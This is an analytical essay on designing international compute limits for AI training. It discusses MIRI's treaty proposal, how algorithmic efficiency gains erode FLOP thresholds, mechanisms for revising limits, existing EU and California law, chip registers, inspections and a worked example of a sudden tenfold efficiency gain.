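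MIRI concludes that the limit should be cautious, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It adds that current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. For example, AI companies have said they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

MIRI set the limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, a run that costs about a million dollars, partly because it expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. If training efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a run of 10^24 FLOP would after two years achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. That is more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, so a limit that looked severe in 2025 could permit a better model than R1 by late 2027.

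The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to spare ordinary users. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. The proposal also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. States can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to stop people from greatly improving them with reinforcement learning.

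MIRI calls these thresholds a gamble. They are safe only if nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods known when the agreement starts, and if no secret research reduces the compute needed to below 10^22 FLOP.

### Holding the algorithms still

A limit would last much longer if drafters could keep g close to 1. The MIRI proposal tries to do this with a list of approved training techniques. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the list, and American and Chinese inspectors must check the code on site and approve the run in writing. If the inspectors found a newer algorithm, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

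For declared runs, the list addresses the cause of the problem, since a new algorithm can't erode the margin if nobody may use it. But inspectors would have to recognise an unfamiliar method in someone else's code, where it might be disguised. The list also does nothing about hidden chips or runs below 10^22.

The proposal therefore also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. It does not restrict work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis. An international office would divide restricted research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a banned category, which nobody would be allowed to fund, teach or publish.

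Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. First, steady progress would eventually make home computers dangerous. Second, progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at the usual rate. The next such jump might come with little warning. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's.

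To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers from any member country and place their own auditors in high-risk organisations. The international office could also monitor researchers' employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

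### Too strict, or too hard to enforce?

A low limit gives up benefits, and MIRI admits that setting it too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement mentions that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and the agreement would allow no successors at that scale. MIRI says that existing models would stay in service and that the technical body could approve larger runs for safe purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine. These provisions would preserve some of the value, but they would not replace better general-purpose models, and each approved run would give a developer a legal reason to own a large cluster.

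One commenter on MIRI's essay doubts that states could enforce such limits. The commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours of work for one H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and would therefore choose a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing a limit that low. MIRI concedes that even its limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored site probably can't be monitored reliably. It argues that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and that a run that long might be noticed. This argument depends on the research ban, because each threefold gain in efficiency cuts the time needed to a third.

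The research ban is the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without anyone noticing. The ban would also punish people for teaching and publishing, and its interviews and employment checks could help a government control scientists for other reasons. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, went further and would have monitored researchers' whereabouts and restricted all research into AI beyond machine learning.

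Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. They also argue that without a research ban, states would have to monitor everyone's computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This last argument is the most persuasive, but only if the ban would slow research. If secret research continued at nearly the same pace, states would have to monitor computers as well as restrict scientists.

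The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would instead make all AI research public. Inspectors could then see how fast efficiency was rising and adjust the limit, but hidden projects would benefit from the research too. Efficiency should rise more slowly under a ban, but much of the remaining progress would be secret.

### Four ways to change the limit

A treaty can schedule reductions in its limit. If the limit falls threefold a year and g is 3, the margin stays the same. If g turns out to be 6, the margin halves every year, so a ninefold margin lasts 3.2 years, compared with 1.2 years under a fixed limit. But the schedule continues even if progress stops, and a state that wants to relax it needs the other state's consent.

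A technical body can adjust an agreement's thresholds in response to evidence. Under the MIRI proposal, the body's director could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either could restore the old, higher limit by withholding approval. Negotiators could instead keep an emergency cut in force until both governments agreed to lift it. They would probably then have to limit the size of the cuts the director could make, since neither government would want an official to be able to shut down its industry.

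The earlier draft gave these decisions to a council of 15 states, which would vote if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could have changed the limit against the wishes of both the United States and China. *Article XIV*, from If Anyone Builds It, also let any member state propose amendments. Smaller states might prefer this version, but the two countries with most of the chips would have little reason to join.

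Periodic review is the most familiar method and the slowest. The MIRI proposal schedules a conference every three years to review the whole agreement. If the limit could be changed only at these conferences, it would have to start 27 times lower to leave enough margin at g = 3, and 216 times lower at g = 6. Lowering a limit of 10^26 by a factor of 216 would put it below the floor of 10^24.

An expiry date can push the parties to renegotiate a limit, depending on what happens if they fail to agree. If the limit ends, a state that wants to build larger models only has to wait, but if a stricter limit replaces it, that state has a reason to negotiate.

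| Method | Who could block it | How a party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reductions | Nobody, short of leaving the treaty | By rushing through large runs before each cut |
| Technical body | Any government with a veto | By getting a sympathetic director appointed |
| Periodic review | Any party, if decisions need consensus | By demanding unrelated concessions |
| Expiry date | Whoever prefers what follows | By stalling until the date passes |

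Scheduled reductions plus an emergency power for the director look like the best combination for two rivals. The schedule covers expected progress without a vote, so the director only has to deal with surprises.

### What existing laws allow

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change its compute threshold. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The Commission can amend this figure by a delegated act, and the AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The amendment becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states sit, objects within three months, a period they can extend to six. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the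 renewal.

The Act also provides for cases where the threshold misclassifies a model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't pose one.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model using a threshold of 10^26 operations, which only the legislature can change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. On the legislature's normal timetable, a change recommended in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. By then, reaching a given capability would take a third to a sixth as much compute as in January 2027.

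Both laws are under political pressure. A commenter on MIRI's essay mentions the EU's plans to simplify its rules and a Trump executive order that undermines SB 53. Congress could also override state laws. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in mid-2026, reported that the Senate Commerce Committee was planning to consider legislation on frontier AI.

Under both laws, crossing the threshold brings duties such as risk assessment, not a ban. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute this way, as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* agrees and adds that every threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. A filter can be somewhat wrong because officials examine each selected model more closely. A treaty that bans everything above its threshold and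 permits everything below it has no such second check, so it needs a larger margin.

### Rules on chips and companies

Rules on making and selling chips don't depend on how anyone trains a model. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, factories would sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and American and Chinese auditors would check the sales together. The MIRI proposal would also allow a cap on the number of AI chips made each year, so that no state could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement. Better algorithms still make each chip more useful to a violator, but they don't make chips easier to produce in secret.

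Governments can also regulate the companies that develop AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees serious objections to regulating either models or their uses, and notes that rules on uses are often more burdensome. Rules on a company's research budget would directly slow the search for better algorithms. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety work, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. The government would adjust these shares according to measured capabilities.

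They also suggest that companies should use only models at least nine months old to automate their research. Ideally, they would cap the risk itself, for example at less than 1 per cent existential risk a month, but they admit that such judgements are subjective. Rival governments would be unlikely to agree on them. A risk of 1 per cent a month also adds up to about 11 per cent a year.

Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of such a rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. They expect that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and they consider this most likely insufficient by itself. A year would still be valuable if governments used it to prepare the stronger agreement that Larsen and Dean want.

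*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every rule of this kind depends on audited reports of how companies use their compute. Without those reports, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A state could do the same under a treaty, so rules on companies can add to chip tracking but can't replace it.

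### Paying for inspection early

Better inspection technology makes a limit last longer by letting inspectors monitor smaller runs. Monitoring runs a tenth the size would add 2.1 years at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 6.

However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could resist a capable state, and expect it to take another one or two years to add them to chips that monitors already track. The total is three to seven years, while a floor of 10^24 lasts between 2.6 and 4.2 years. If governments start this work only when the treaty takes effect, the limit may stop working before the mechanisms are in place.

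### Indicators that trigger a review

Parties can agree in advance that certain measurements will trigger a decision. The think tank IFP proposes such a rule for automated AI research. A company that exceeded a set threshold would get incentives to move resources from the risky work to new applications or to safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would apply the idea to a whole treaty. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, states would pause AI when their AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. This could lead to disputes, because an American and a Chinese institute might judge the same model differently.

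A measured indicator would be harder to dispute. Every few months, the treaty's technical body could train a small model with the best published methods and record how much compute it took to reach a fixed score. A run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $7,000 if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. The results would give both governments the same estimate of g, and a sudden fall in the compute needed would trigger a cut. The body would also need a few bigger tests, because some methods help mainly in large runs. It could not measure unpublished methods. Under the MIRI proposal, the technical body could similarly test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP and revise the thresholds based on the results.

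Other useful indicators would be the largest model anyone has trained over the internet and the number of chips missing from the register.

### Inspecting faster than a state can cheat

Breakout time is the time between the start of a violation and the completion of what the agreement forbids. Inspections help only if detection, the decision to act and the response together take less time than the breakout. Better algorithms also shorten the breakout time. If a dangerous run takes 100 days on 29,000 H100s today, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the same run will take 33 days after one year and 11 days after two. At g = 6, it will take 17 days after one year and less than three after two. Monthly inspections would be adequate at first but nearly useless two years later.

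Under the MIRI proposal, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Until they arrived, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve every inspection, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The earlier draft required only a majority of the council. A better rule for two rivals would give each a fixed number of inspections that the other can't refuse.

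A state might also leave the treaty openly. The proposal requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up its large clusters or disable them under supervision. Without that condition, the notice would give other states little protection, because the departing state could break out within a few weeks.

### A worked case: a tenfold surprise

Suppose a designer drafts a treaty at the start of 2027 and believes a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP. The parties will review the treaty every January, and each decision will take six months to become binding, so L is 1.5 years. The limit should then be at most 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at g = 3 and 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP at g = 6. The designer chooses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a threefold reduction every January.

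The designer also adds a quarterly test run to the agreement. Efficiency normally improves 1.3-fold in a quarter at g = 3 and 1.6-fold at g = 6. If the test shows more than a twofold gain, the limit immediately drops to 10^24, the size of the smallest run that inspectors can monitor. It stays there until both governments agree on a new limit.

Efficiency then triples each year, as expected, until 1 July 2028, when someone discovers a method that makes training ten times more efficient. The compute needed for the capability immediately falls from 1.9 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

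| Provision | What happens after the discovery |
|---|---|
| Limit fixed at 5 × 10^24 | Fails at once, at 2.6 times what the capability needs |
| Threefold cut each January | Holds until mid-August, at 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Cut to 10^24 after a test run | Holds until early February 2029, if the method is public |
| Ordinary January review | Takes effect in July 2029, when the capability needs only 6.4 × 10^23 |
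| List of approved techniques | Holds for declared runs, if inspectors recognise the new method |
| Chip register | Still limits hidden projects, but they need a tenth as many chips |
| Inspections at 24 hours' notice | Work only if inspectors already know where to go |

If the last test run took place just before the discovery, the next one would follow in October. For about six weeks a legal run could then produce the capability, unless the list of approved techniques prevented it. Monthly tests would close most of this gap for little extra money.

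If the discoverer keeps the method secret, the test runs will not reveal it, and the list becomes the main protection against declared runs. The list gives no protection against a hidden project, which would have needed about 5,600 H100s for 100 days before the discovery and would need only 560 for the same period afterwards. A state that had hidden 20,000 H100s, the low end of what the AI Futures Project's percentages imply for China today, could finish the run in less than three days instead of four weeks. Inspectors could not detect the run, get approval for a visit and reach the site in that time, so they would have to find the chips before the run started. The treaty should therefore treat a missing shipment of chips as sufficient reason for an inspection, even without signs of training.

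Even if every provision works, the surprise takes 2.1 years off the treaty's expected 4.2. From February 2029 the capability needs less than 10^24 FLOP, and no enforceable limit on training runs can prevent it. The MIRI proposal covers this situation by requiring owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can no longer verify, and requiring inspectors to confirm that the chips stay off. This rule works at any level of efficiency, but only for chips that inspectors know about. It would also shut down services that millions of people use, so governments are more likely to honour it if they decide beforehand which chips go off first.
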